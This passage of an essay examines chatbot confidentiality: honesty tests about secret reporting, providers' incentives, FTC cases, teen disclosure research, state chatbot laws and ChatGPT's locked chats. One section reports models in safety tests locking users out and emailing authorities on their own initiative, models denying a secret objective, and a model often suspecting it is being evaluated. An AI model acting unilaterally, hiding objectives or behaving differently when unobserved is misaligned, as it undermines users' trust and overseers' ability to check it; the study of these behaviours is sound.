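Ordinary users would have to be able to get the honest answer. In OpenAI's method, a system message requests the confession, and users cannot send system messages. Li and colleagues got their best results by starting with a multiple-choice question and moving gradually to open ones. When they dropped that first question and asked more openly about the secret objective, the model more often denied having one or refused to answer. Questions about whether its behaviour was harmful also worked less well. A worried 14-year-old will type an open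 question, probably only once.

The answer would also have to remain true after the conversation ended. Both methods concern instructions the model has already received or things it has already done, but "Will you tell anyone?" is about the future. The clinic can rewrite its system prompt next month and have another model search the stored chats. The assistant that made the promise would not be involved and could not prevent it.

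A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could instruct some assistants to report users and give others no such instruction, let teenagers and patients ask about reporting in their own words, and count how many of the denials were false. They could repeat the test with the model playing a therapist, since neither experiment shows that honesty training still works when the role involves promising secrecy.

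### When the model does the telling

In all these cases, the company or the operator decides who receives the information. A model connected to e-mail or other tools could also send it to someone on its own initiative.

In safety tests that Anthropic reported in May 2025, Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of systems or e-mailed journalists and the authorities. The testers had staged serious wrongdoing by the user, given the model access to a command line and encouraged it in the system prompt to take initiative. In one scenario involving falsified drug-trial data, it tried to alert American regulators.

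*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) then staged misconduct in a wider range of settings. Reporting differed greatly between model families. Models reported more often when the system prompt urged them to act morally, and less often when the assigned task was complicated or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. Reporting therefore depends heavily on the operator's wording.

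One argument for letting a model report is that it might be the only witness to a serious crime, and people often expect a human professional in that position to act. But a model sees only part of the situation and cannot easily check whether the evidence is genuine. As with alerts to parents, even a small error rate could produce many false accusations. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic accepts that reporting could be justified in principle but tells Claude to treat unauthorised reporting to outsiders as essentially ruled out for now. Its reasons are that Claude's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

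These tests involved apparent fraud and other grave misconduct, and the models could send messages. A 14-year-old who has stopped taking tablets has done nothing comparable, and a plain chatbot with no tools cannot contact anyone. The case is less certain if the clinic's assistant can message the care team. It might do so over missed tablets, and some patients would want it to.

Another problem with testing whether a model will keep a confidence is that the model may suspect it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation. A model that keeps a secret in a test might behave differently when it believes the user is real. The October 2026 Model Spec has a rule against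 one form of this. As Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI's models should treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task shows signs of being an evaluation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise.

The 96% figure does not prove that the model behaves worse outside tests. It might be just as suspicious in ordinary conversations, in which case its behavior might hardly change. To find out, researchers would have to compare test results with the model's behavior with real users, which would mean examining some of the conversations those users had hoped to keep private.

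## What makes a provider's promise costly to break?

A model's provider decides what happens to a conversation afterwards, however honest the model is. A user who cannot watch the provider needs a reason to believe it will keep its promise even when breaking it would be profitable. A commitment device, which is an arrangement made in advance that makes breaking a promise costly or impossible, can supply that reason.

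### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956) showed in *An Essay on Bargaining* how people can gain by limiting their own freedom. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer claims they won't pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe them. But the buyer could first make an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would then cost the buyer over $21,000, more than the house is worth to them. A seller who knows about the bet can believe the buyer's claim.

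Schelling similarly wrote that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise", because few people would lend money to a company or sign a contract with it if they could not sue it.

A weakness of the bet is that the seller could pay the third person to cancel it. Schelling noted that bets with many people would be harder to undo, because that would require negotiating with all of them. A provider's promise to millions of users usually lacks this protection, because consumer terms let the provider change the promise by giving notice, without negotiating.

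A company can also pledge its reputation. Schelling argued that this works only if other people learn both what the company promised and what it then did. People can read a provider's privacy policy, but they cannot see how the provider handled a particular conversation.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways for a national leader to make a threat or commitment believable. Leaders tie their hands by ensuring that backing down later would hurt them, for example by angering voters at home. They sink costs by spending money up front that they cannot recover whatever happens next, for example on mobilising troops. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied both ideas to AI, counting public commitments to test models as tying hands and licensing requirements as sinking costs.

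A provider would tie its hands if it agreed to compensate every user whose confidence it broke. It would sink costs if it spent $20 million on a storage system designed for privacy. Money already spent gives the company no further reason to keep its promise, but the spending could still be evidence of sincerity. Suppose the system attracts $30 million of business for a company that keeps its promise, but only $10 million for one that breaks it, because users find out and leave. Even if the dishonest company made another $5 million from the data, it would lose $5 million overall, so it would not build the system. If users never found out, however, it would take in $35 million, which is $5 million more than the honest company.

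In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff in equilibrium, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. The models suit public disputes, where voters can see whether a leader backs down, but a chatbot's users have no comparable view of its provider.

### How likely must discovery be?

A provider that cares only about money will keep a promise if the expected cost of breaking it is greater than the gain:

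p × L > g

A provider that breaks its promise gains an amount g. If somebody discovers the breach, which happens with probability p, the provider also loses an amount L, including fines, damages and lost customers. On average, the provider therefore profits from a breach whenever g is greater than p × L.

Suppose a provider could make $5 million by secretly selling conversations and would lose $50 million if anyone found out. Selling them would lose money on average only if the chance of discovery exceeded 10%. If the chance were 2%, the loss would have to exceed $250 million to make selling unprofitable, and if it were 0.1%, $5 billion.

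Confidentiality promises are weak mainly because a provider that breaks one is unlikely to be penalized. Users can seldom detect a breach themselves, so somebody else has to notice it. If there is a 20% chance that an employee or journalist exposes the breach, a 50% chance that a regulator then brings a case, and an 80% chance that the case succeeds, the provider has only an 8% chance of paying a penalty. The penalty alone would then have to exceed $62.5 million to deter a breach that gains the provider $5 million.

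Delay weakens the threat further. In a case described below, the regulator settled eleven and a half years after the alleged breach. If a company discounts future costs by 10% a year, a $50 million loss that far ahead counts as about $17 million when it decides whether to break its promise, and the chance of incurring that loss would have to exceed 30% to deter the company.

A company also cannot lose more than it has. Schelling's example is a contractor with no assets to pay damages. If the provider in the illustration has only $20 million left, no fine will deter it unless the chance of discovery exceeds 25%. Penalties therefore deter a failing company less, just when it most needs the money its records could bring.

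The formula assumes that a provider decides whether to keep its promise only by weighing gains against losses. It therefore underestimates the reliability of companies that keep promises they could profitably break, and overestimates that of careless companies, which may break a promise without ever deciding to. For example, a company may fail to fix a faulty deletion system, in which case g is the money it saves on repairs.

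### Fines and consumer protection

Consumer-protection law mainly raises L. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalised an order against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that had promised to disclose health data only for limited purposes. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp gave Facebook, Snapchat and other companies users' e-mail addresses, IP addresses and answers to a health questionnaire for advertising. The alleged sharing lasted from 2013 to 2020, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. In 2020 the company denied newspaper reports of the sharing, according to NetSec.news' *FTC Proposes Multi-Million-Dollar Penalty for BetterHelp to Resolve Consumer Privacy Violations*. BetterHelp paid $7.8 million for partial refunds and did not admit wrongdoing.

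The same year, a federal court ordered Amazon to pay a larger civil penalty, $25 million, in a case about its voice assistant, Alexa, the Department of Justice announced. The FTC said Amazon had repeatedly assured parents and other users that they could delete Alexa recordings, but kept some of the data for years and used it to improve Alexa. When parents asked for deletion, Amazon allegedly deleted files from some databases and kept them in others.

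The two breaches differ in how easily an outsider could have found them. A technically skilled person can sometimes see an app sending data to an advertiser, but no parent could see a second copy inside Amazon. Most of what a chatbot provider might do with a conversation is equally hidden.

The dating app OkCupid is the clearest example of a low p. According to the FTC, OkCupid gave an unrelated company nearly three million users' photos, along with location data, in September 2014, contrary to its privacy policy. The recipient was Clarifai, which makes facial recognition software. The transfer became public only in 2019, through The New York Times (ID Tech Wire, 2026). The FTC alleges that OkCupid and its affiliate Match then denied involvement and tried to obstruct the investigation. The agency went to court in May 2022, according to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading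 users about biometric data sharing*, and the parties filed a settlement on 30 March 2026.

That settlement includes no payment. *FTC's OkCupid/Match Case Signals Return to Section 5 Deception Complaints*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that the recipient, Clarifai, paid nothing for the photos. OkCupid's founders were investors in Clarifai, so any benefit probably went to them personally. A penalty on a company may do little to deter people inside it who stand to gain separately.

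The FTC's power to recover money has also shrunk. Between 2016 and 2020 it returned an estimated $11.2 billion to consumers under one section of its governing law, according to Mintz's *Show Me the Money* (2026). In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that this section does not allow such payments. The agency can still seek money by other routes, but they are slower or narrower.

Having to repay all the profits from a broken promise won't deter a provider that thinks it might not be caught. If the loss L equals the gain g, the expected loss p × L is smaller than g unless discovery is certain. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme, rented out customer data after promising not to. In a 2004 settlement with the FTC, it gave up the $4,608 it had earned from doing so.

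Civil penalties can far exceed the profits. Where a law provides for them, the maximum is now $53,088 per violation, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *FTC Enforcement Priorities*, so 1,000 violations could cost about $53 million. Law360's *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit* reports that TikTok agreed to pay $400 million over claims that it illegally collected data from young children. But the federal children's privacy law behind both that case and the Alexa penalty protects only children under 13, so it would not cover the 14-year-old who told a chatbot about the tablets.

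The main objection to these penalties is that a company can avoid them by promising less, since they punish false promises. ArentFox Schiff advises clients to avoid phrases such as "we never" unless they know the statement is true and will stay true until the next policy update. This advice is sensible, but if every provider follows it, users will get vaguer policies rather than more private services.

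Supporters can reply that orders require more than payment. BetterHelp had to obtain consent before certain disclosures, limit how long it keeps health data and tell the recipients to delete what it had sent them. The OkCupid order lasts 20 years and gives the FTC broad powers to monitor compliance, which should raise both p and L for a second breach. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million over claims that it had violated a 2011 order by targeting ads with phone numbers it had collected for security.

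A regulator can also reverse its own orders. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its final order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it "unduly burdens" AI innovation, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. The case concerned fake customer reviews rather than privacy, but it shows that L can depend on who runs the regulator.

Cases about chatbots are at an early stage. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to explain, among other things, how they use and share personal information from conversations, but this was for a study and carried no penalty. On 14 October 2026 eight American states sued OpenAI in their own courts. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, describes the suits as mainly about safety claims and harm to minors, but some include privacy claims. Montana alleges that OpenAI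 collected minors' data and precise locations without consent, and Arkansas alleges that it collected minors' data for targeted advertising. The states want civil penalties and the deletion of data. On the same day the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, including requests for documents on their privacy policies.

Italy fined the maker of the companion chatbot Replika €5 million under European data protection law (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). That case was largely about age checks and the legal basis for using data. None of these actions has yet led to a penalty for breaking a promise to keep a chatbot conversation confidential.

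### Damages for users

A contract could raise L without waiting for a regulator. Suppose a provider agreed to pay $1,000 to every user whose conversation it disclosed beyond the stated limits. Disclosing 50,000 users' conversations would cost it $50 million, the loss assumed in the illustration above. The total payment would grow with the number of people harmed, as the provider's gain from disclosure probably would.

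Consumer contracts usually limit what a provider would have to pay for breaking its promise. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024 capped its total liability to a user at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Suing over one leaked conversation would seldom be worthwhile for that amount.

Fixed damages would spare users from having to put a dollar value on embarrassment, but courts in the United States generally refuse to enforce an agreed sum that is out of proportion to the likely harm. A provider whose breaches are very unlikely to be discovered therefore can't make up for that by promising each user a million dollars.

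Legislators can set the damages instead. Illinois allows people to claim $1,000 or $5,000 for violations of its biometric privacy law, and Facebook settled a class action under that law for $650 million. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, also lets individuals sue, which Mills presents as a way to litigate without waiting for regulators. But it covers matters such as suicide prevention and telling users that they are talking to an AI, so it may not cover a broken promise of confidentiality. Users must still find out about a violation before they can sue under any of these laws.

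### A duty of secrecy

A doctor who reveals a patient's secret can lose the right to practise, so the person who broke the confidence bears much of the penalty. When a technology company breaks a confidence, its shareholders usually pay the fine. Several proposals would impose duties closer to a doctor's on companies that hold personal data.

The law professor Jack Balkin has argued since the mid-2010s that such companies should be "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act loyally in another person's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. In 2018, Senator Brian Schatz and colleagues introduced the Data Care Act in the US Senate, but Congress did not pass it. The Act would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services, and required them to bind anyone they shared the data with to the same duties.

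Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors already owe duties to shareholders. They argued that a company that earns its money by exploiting users' data cannot be loyal to both users and shareholders. Balkin replied that a statute could put the duty to users first, since directors have no right to break the law for profit. His reply seems legally correct, but a duty of loyalty is vague, which is a problem in practice. Schelling warned that a commitment loses force when it leaves room for discretion. A promise to delete data within 30 days is easier to enforce than a promise to act in the user's interest.

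In mid-2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an "AI privilege" that would extend legal privilege to conversations with an assistant. OpenAI had its own interest in such a rule, because it was then fighting the order to preserve users' chats. A privilege would hide evidence of some crimes, although lawmakers could make exceptions, as they do for therapists. It also would not by itself stop a company from using the chats for advertising or training, so a patient would need a duty of secrecy as well.

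### Publishing what the authorities get

Signal, an encrypted messaging service, publishes its responses to some legal demands. In 2016 a federal grand jury in Virginia asked it for information about two phone numbers. One had no Signal account. For the other, Signal supplied all it had, which was the time the user registered and the date the account last connected.

Such a record is better evidence than an advertisement because a company that hides data from a grand jury risks prosecution. It also lets outsiders compare the promise with what the company produced, which raises p. But one response describes only one moment. The service could start keeping more data the following week, and its next response might remain secret for years. A long series of responses partly answers this objection, since the company would have had to repeat the same lie under legal compulsion each time. Totals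 are less useful because a figure like OpenAI's count of the accounts it disclosed shows how often the authorities obtain data, but not how much a single account contains.

A warrant canary is a public statement that a company has not received a certain kind of secret order. If the company receives one and may not disclose it, it removes the statement, and readers who notice can infer why. Reddit's transparency report for 2014 stated that it had never received a national security letter (a secret demand for records) or any other classified request for user information. The report for 2015 omitted that statement, and Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, would not comment.

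A warrant canary, a published statement that a company has received no secret orders, is hard to interpret when it disappears. The company might have removed it because of an order, legal caution or a redesign of the page. A coalition that included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, tracked canaries on a public website but stopped in 2016, partly for this reason. A court might also order a company to leave the statement up after it becomes false. Defenders reply that American law makes it difficult to compel someone to lie, though the courts have not settled whether this applies to canaries. Even a reliable canary would reveal only that the company had received an order, and users could not take back what they had already shared.

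### Employees who speak up

Whistleblower protection raises p by making it safer for staff to report a breach. In 2022 Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, told US authorities that the company did not reliably delete the data of people who closed their accounts. Twitter disputed his claims. The state lawsuits against OpenAI also draw partly on whistleblowers, according to Zweifel-Keegan.

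A secret sale of conversations is more likely to be reported when more employees know about it. If two employees know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, just below the 10% needed in the illustration. With ten employees, the chance rises to about 40%.

The chances that individual employees will report a breach are not really independent, because colleagues share the same managers and the same fears. A company can also restrict knowledge of a breach to a few people, or automate the breach so that hardly anyone needs to know. An employee who copies chats to prove wrongdoing exposes the users a second time. The law can reduce this risk by protecting employees who report to a regulator, which could then demand the records under seal. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive covers breaches of privacy and data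 protection law, but a worker who objects to something the privacy policy permits may have nothing unlawful to report.

### Having nothing to disclose

Schelling described two countries that want to agree not to use an island for military purposes. If neither can trust the other, they may have to destroy the island's usefulness. A provider that does not keep conversations does something similar. It reduces g, because it has no conversations to sell, and it makes some breaches impossible. In the Alexa case, the FTC described the children's recordings that Amazon retained as a valuable database for training, and deleting them would have removed the temptation to use them.

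Signal's answer to the grand jury shows that this can work, but Signal only carries messages between people. An assistant has to process the text to reply, so the text exists on a server at least briefly unless the model runs on the user's device. A provider that keeps nothing also cannot offer memory across chats, investigate abuse later or let a reviewer decide whether to warn a parent. Some users would miss these, and the loss could be serious for a teenager in danger.

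A provider can reduce the cost by keeping notes on the user's device or by deleting each chat soon after it ends. Users still cannot check that it does either, so some designs use sealed hardware and others rely on outside inspectors.

When nobody can observe the conduct itself, Schelling advised penalizing something related that can be observed, such as carrying a weapon rather than using it. A regulator following this advice would punish a provider for keeping old conversations at all, without needing to prove that anyone had misused them. An inspector could look for stored files far more easily than for evidence that an employee once read one.

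### Court orders, sales and new policies

Most of these devices discourage a provider from choosing to break its promise. They offer less protection when a judge, a buyer or a new policy changes what the provider may or must do.

| Device | Term it changes | Against a court order | After a sale | After a change of policy | What a lay user can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer-protection penalties | L | No protection | Disputed, unless an order binds the buyer | May protect old chats | News of past cases |
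| Contractual damages | L | No protection | Only if the buyer takes over the contract | Only if the contract forbids the change | The sum, if stated plainly |
| Legal duty of secrecy | L | Only with a privilege | Yes, if the law binds the buyer | Yes | That the law exists |
| Published legal responses | p | Reveal what the court obtained | Describe the old owner | Describe the old practice | A public page |
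| Warrant canary | p | May reveal a secret order | Buyer can drop it | Provider can drop it | A missing sentence |
| Whistleblower protection | p | No protection | Yes, where the law applies | Little, if the change is lawful | Nothing until someone speaks |
| Not collecting data | g | Yes, for past chats | Yes, for past chats | Yes, for past chats | Nothing |

A court order can make a confidentiality promise costly to keep rather than to break, because a provider that refuses to hand over chats can face fines for contempt. Privacy policies also normally make an exception for legal demands, so a provider that obeys one doesn't break its promise.

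Whether users stay protected after a company is sold depends on whether its duties are legally binding. Before its bankruptcy, Character.AI had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features. The states are concerned that a buyer could reverse those restrictions, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). By contrast, the OkCupid order also applies to any dating service that succeeds OkCupid.

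Old conversations have some protection from a new policy. In the Gateway Learning case, the FTC objected, among other things, that the company had rewritten its policy and applied the new version to data it had collected under the old one. A provider can still change the rules for future chats, though an existing order can give the regulator some influence there too. In October 2025 the Center for Digital Democracy (2025), a campaign group, urged the FTC to use its order against Meta to scrutinise how the company planned to use data from its chatbots.

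A fixed payment would be the easiest device to show to a patient. The clinic could print one sentence on its notice stating how much it would pay for breaking a confidence and which disclosures would count as a breach. The patient would then know roughly what a breach would cost the clinic, but would still be unable to tell whether one had occurred.

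## What should users be told, and do they understand it?

Penalties and damages help users only if they know what the provider or the clinic has promised. Therapists, who faced this problem long before software companies did, give clients a limits-of-confidentiality statement before the conversation. It explains which disclosures the therapist will pass on, and to whom.

*Limits of Confidentiality* (2018), a handout from a Canadian practice called the Counselling Institute, begins, "Psychotherapy is confidential, with the below stated exceptions." The therapist must disclose relevant information if a client intends to harm someone else, and must report suspected child abuse. If a client reveals a plan for suicide, the therapist will try to notify the family and may seek emergency psychiatric admission. Few clients would guess that the therapist will also report animal abuse, including hoarding.

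The Australian Psychological Society's code of ethics requires psychologists to explain the legal limits of confidentiality before the professional relationship begins, according to *Introducing limits of confidentiality in real-life consultations*. Some therapists would rather build trust first. Waiting is riskier for a chatbot, because a user may type a secret in the first message.

Researchers have rarely checked whether clients understand these statements. Lamont-Mills, Christensen and Moses (2018), in *Confidentiality and informed consent in counselling and psychotherapy*, searched for studies published between 2007 and 2017 and found seven relevant ones, none mainly about clients' understanding. In one, 94% of the American psychologists' consent forms examined were rated difficult to read, and about 82% required a 12th-grade reading level, when the average American read at a 9th-grade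 level. In another, most of the adolescents surveyed did not know what confidentiality meant in counselling. *A Matter of Trust*, a 2024 article on young psychiatric patients, reports that they tend to know confidentiality has limits but not which topics a doctor may raise with their parents.

### Does stating the exceptions make people say less?

Teenagers' worries about privacy affect whether they see a doctor. *Confidentiality in health care* (1993) surveyed high-school students. Among those with a regular doctor, 86% would go to that doctor with a physical illness, but only 57% would go with questions about pregnancy, AIDS or substance abuse that they wanted to keep private.

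In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, Ford and colleagues (1997) report a randomised trial of 562 students at three suburban public high schools in California. Each student listened to a recording of a visit to a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or did not mention it. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor and whether they would return.

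With either promise, 46.5% of students were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use and mental health, compared with 39% when the doctor did not mention confidentiality. The differences were larger for return visits.

| What the doctor said | Students willing to return |
|---|---|
| Nothing about confidentiality | 53% (93 of 175) |
| Confidential, with exceptions | 62% (122 of 196) |
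| Confidential, without exceptions | 72% (137 of 190) |

Mentioning exceptions reduced willingness to return by a statistically significant ten percentage points. But willingness was still nine points higher for the doctor who mentioned them than for the one who said nothing about confidentiality. This second difference is less certain, because it falls just short of the usual threshold for significance in a simple comparison of the counts. The students were also imagining a visit to a stranger, so their answers may not predict what they would do with their own doctor.

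Ford and colleagues called for research to find a statement that explains the limits without discouraging teenagers from seeking care. Better wording may not be enough. In an earlier survey experiment, *If It's Not Absolutely Confidential, Will Information Be Disclosed* (1993), people told of any limits were less willing to disclose than people promised absolute confidentiality. It made no difference whether the explanation was brief or detailed.

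The exceptions themselves do affect people's willingness to disclose. *Confidentiality Limits of Managed Care and Clients’ Willingness to Self-Disclose* compared the standard limits on confidentiality with the reporting that American managed-care insurers typically require from therapists. Clients and potential clients were less willing under the insurers' requirements.

The effect may be especially large for suicidal thoughts, which ChatGPT's parental alerts are meant to detect. *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of 12- to 17-year-olds in which 8% reported suicidal thoughts when promised confidentiality, compared with 1% when the researchers said they would inform parents.

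*Using The Case-Study Methodology to Teach Ethics to Public Health Students* describes a trial, possibly the same one, in which some young people reported suicidal thoughts and the ethics boards required the researchers to break confidentiality. The researchers then added this exception to the consent form, and the number of such reports fell significantly. Participants who enrolled before and after the change may also have differed in other ways.

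Adults show a similar pattern. In *The Impact of Varying Levels of Confidentiality on Disclosure of Suicidal Thoughts* (2015), researchers asked 789 members of the US National Guard about suicidal thoughts twice. About 6.0% reported them on a questionnaire that could lead to a referral to military mental health staff, and 9.4% on one that could not. Based on the paper's percentages, about 45 people disclosed such thoughts only on the private questionnaire, and about 18 only on the one that could lead to a referral. Fear of referral cannot explain those 18 answers. The researchers did not vary the order of the questionnaires, which may have affected the results.

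Even a careful explanation of the limits of confidentiality does not remove people's fear of what a disclosure will trigger. Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, studied adults with recent suicidal thoughts who answered phone surveys three times a day for 30 days. The researchers explained beforehand that a high score would prompt a call from the team, but that survey answers alone would not lead to a visit from emergency services. Of the 81 participants who remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey, 48 (59%) later admitted that they had concealed or understated them at least once. Those who considered doing so most often said they did not want the call, and about half feared a visit from emergency services. None of the 78 completed calls led the team to involve the police or arrange a hospital stay.

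Suppose the 8% and 1% figures applied to 1,000 teenagers using a chatbot. Eighty would mention suicidal thoughts to the chatbot if its provider told nobody, but only ten would if the provider told parents. The parents of those ten could act, but the other seventy would lose whatever help the chatbot might have given them. The real numbers could be very different, because answering a researcher's questionnaire is not much like confiding in a chatbot.

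A provider could avoid this loss by not mentioning the exception, but it would be misleading users, and the extra disclosures would probably stop once they found out. In *Exploring Adolescent Experiences with Disclosing Self-Injurious Thoughts and Behaviors Across Settings*, the most common barrier to disclosure was fear that a health worker would tell a parent. Adolescents who had no part in the decision to break their confidentiality were less likely to expect to disclose again. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to tell teenagers before telling their parents.

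Having fewer exceptions to confidentiality may help more than explaining them better. Knorr and Ammerman asked participants what would have made them comfortable reporting their thoughts, and 43 gave usable answers. Of these, 23 wanted the researchers to drop safety procedures such as calls, police checks and hospital stays, or make them optional. Six wanted detailed information about the procedures, and three found it reassuring that the team would check on them.

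### What children must be told

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, publishes a Children's Code for online services. The ICO's *Parental controls* describes the code's standard that a service that lets parents monitor a child's activity should give the child "an obvious sign", such as a lit-up icon, while monitoring is happening. The ICO also recommends giving teenagers material that explains the balance between parents' and children's privacy rights. In its checklist on parental controls, it warns that a service may break data protection law if children do not know these controls are in place.

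ChatGPT's alerts don't fit this rule neatly. Parents with linked accounts cannot read the chats and hear about them only in rare cases. A permanent icon could show the 14-year-old that the account is linked, but not whether a message about stopping tablets would trigger an alert to the parents.

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, and the UK's version of it require organisations to explain how they use personal data in "clear and plain language", particularly to children. The ICO's *Transparency* adds that services should give short explanations when they start using the data, and should not promise protections they do not routinely provide. OpenAI would therefore struggle to justify telling British teenagers that it will warn a parent about every suicidal message, since campaigners who tested four accounts in October received alerts on only two.

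A child's data does not automatically belong to the parents. The ICO's *Detailed findings*, from a review of financial firms, gives the example of a 14-year-old whose parents ask the bank for statements to see what the child is buying. If the child understands their rights and objects, the bank breaks the law by handing over the statements, unless that is clearly in the child's best interests. A chatbot company that told a British parent that their child had missed tablets would probably have to rely on a similar exception.

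### What American chatbot laws require

US state legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares companion chatbot laws in 12 states. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in force by September, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Their common themes are telling users that they are talking to an AI, protecting minors, responding to crises, and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, but the common themes do not include telling users who can read their conversations.

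Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators to disclose clearly that a companion chatbot is not human. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes that the law excludes general virtual assistants, so it may not cover an ordinary chatbot that a teenager uses for homework. According to *Washington Gov. Ferguson Signs HB 2225 Requiring AI Companion Chatbot Disclosures*, an anonymous summary, minors must receive the reminder every hour, and the law bans encouraging them to keep secrets from their parents.

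Users who are reminded that the chatbot is not human still don't learn whether humans can read the chat. The reminder might even make some users confide more, like the woman who felt safer telling ChatGPT about traumatic experiences because it was not a person.

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Another New York law, signed in October 2026 and effective from 1 January 2027, bars developers from designing chatbots that pretend to be human or encourage self-harm when talking to children (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Providers must check users' ages and then delete the age data, but this rule does not cover what a child writes afterwards. California's September laws include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher,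 *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026).

Other states have restricted chatbots that offer therapy. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app maker, omits Colorado and Maine but includes Utah, which regulates mental health chatbots without banning them. Utah's 2025 law, H.B. 452, comes closest to a confidentiality rule. With some exceptions, it forbids suppliers from selling or sharing users' identifiable health information or what users type.

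Tennessee's law prohibits AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals. This should stop a "therapist" character from inventing a licence number, but the character could still promise to keep a secret without claiming to be licensed.

### Labels, private modes and lights

Few people read long notices, so companies also use labels, icons and lights. These can fail because they are inaccurate, or because people miss or misunderstand them.

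A privacy label summarises an app's data practices in a standard format. In *Standardizing Privacy Notices* (2010), an online study of 764 people by Kelley and colleagues, readers found information faster and more accurately with standard formats than with ordinary privacy policies. But in *See No Evil* (2023), the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular apps in Google's store with the apps' privacy policies, and judged nearly 80% false or misleading. Developers had filled in the labels themselves. A label could help the patient compare two assistants, but only if somebody checked what the companies had written.

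Private-browsing notices show that an accurate statement can still leave people with false beliefs. Private mode mainly stops a browser from keeping a history on the device. In *Your Secrets Are Safe* (2018), Wu and colleagues showed each of 460 people one of 13 explanations of private mode, 12 of them from real browsers, and asked what would happen in 20 situations. The browsers' explanations did not correct most of the misconceptions tested, such as the belief that private mode prevents tracking by websites or the network provider. Some explanations made certain misconceptions more common. The word "private" probably suggests more protection than the text beneath it describes.

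Recording lights are simpler, but people have to notice them. An early draft of the Children's Code gave the example of a light that switches on when a connected toy records sound, according to *The ICO's Age Appropriate Design Code* (Falzone, 2019). In a test of laptop camera lights in *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff et al., 2015), fewer than half of the participants working on the computer noticed the light, and very few of those doing other tasks did. A camera can also record with its light off, as Brocker and Checkoway showed in *iSeeYou* (2014) by reprogramming the cameras in some older Apple computers.

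A recording light would also tell a chatbot user very little, because the service records every message. A notice that the assistant has saved a memory is more informative, since it can show what was saved and offer a way to delete it. But the memory tests by Jarin and colleagues suggest that an assistant can save a detail without announcing it, so even users who understand every notice could be unaware of much of what the service has stored. It is also unclear whether users understand that deleting a saved memory leaves the original chat in place.

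### What the lock on a chat does

In October 2026 OpenAI began introducing Locked Chats, which hides selected ChatGPT conversations from the user's ordinary history and search. The user opens them with a four-digit PIN or, on some mobile devices, the device's own unlocking method. According to *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026), the feature is meant for people who share a device or screen.

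The lock does not change how long OpenAI keeps the conversation or whether the company can use it for training. It also does not add end-to-end encryption, which would prevent OpenAI from reading the text. In ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, locked chats remain in the logs available through OpenAI's compliance system. If the user has already shared a link to the conversation, anyone with the link can still read what was shared.

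ChatGPT also has a Temporary Chat mode, which offers different protections. The table combines Tronco's account with OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ*.

| Question | Locked chat | Temporary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone who borrows the phone find it? | Only by unlocking it | Not from the history after the user leaves the chat |
| How long may OpenAI keep it? | As long as an ordinary saved chat | Up to 30 days, for safety purposes |
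| Can OpenAI use it to improve its models? | Yes, if the user's setting allows it | No, while it remains temporary |
| Can it create memories? | Yes, for use in other locked chats | No |

The feature does what some users wanted. In *Private Locked Conversations in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for a way to hide individual chats from relatives and colleagues who share a device. That protection may matter more than any training setting to a 14-year-old whose brother borrows their phone.

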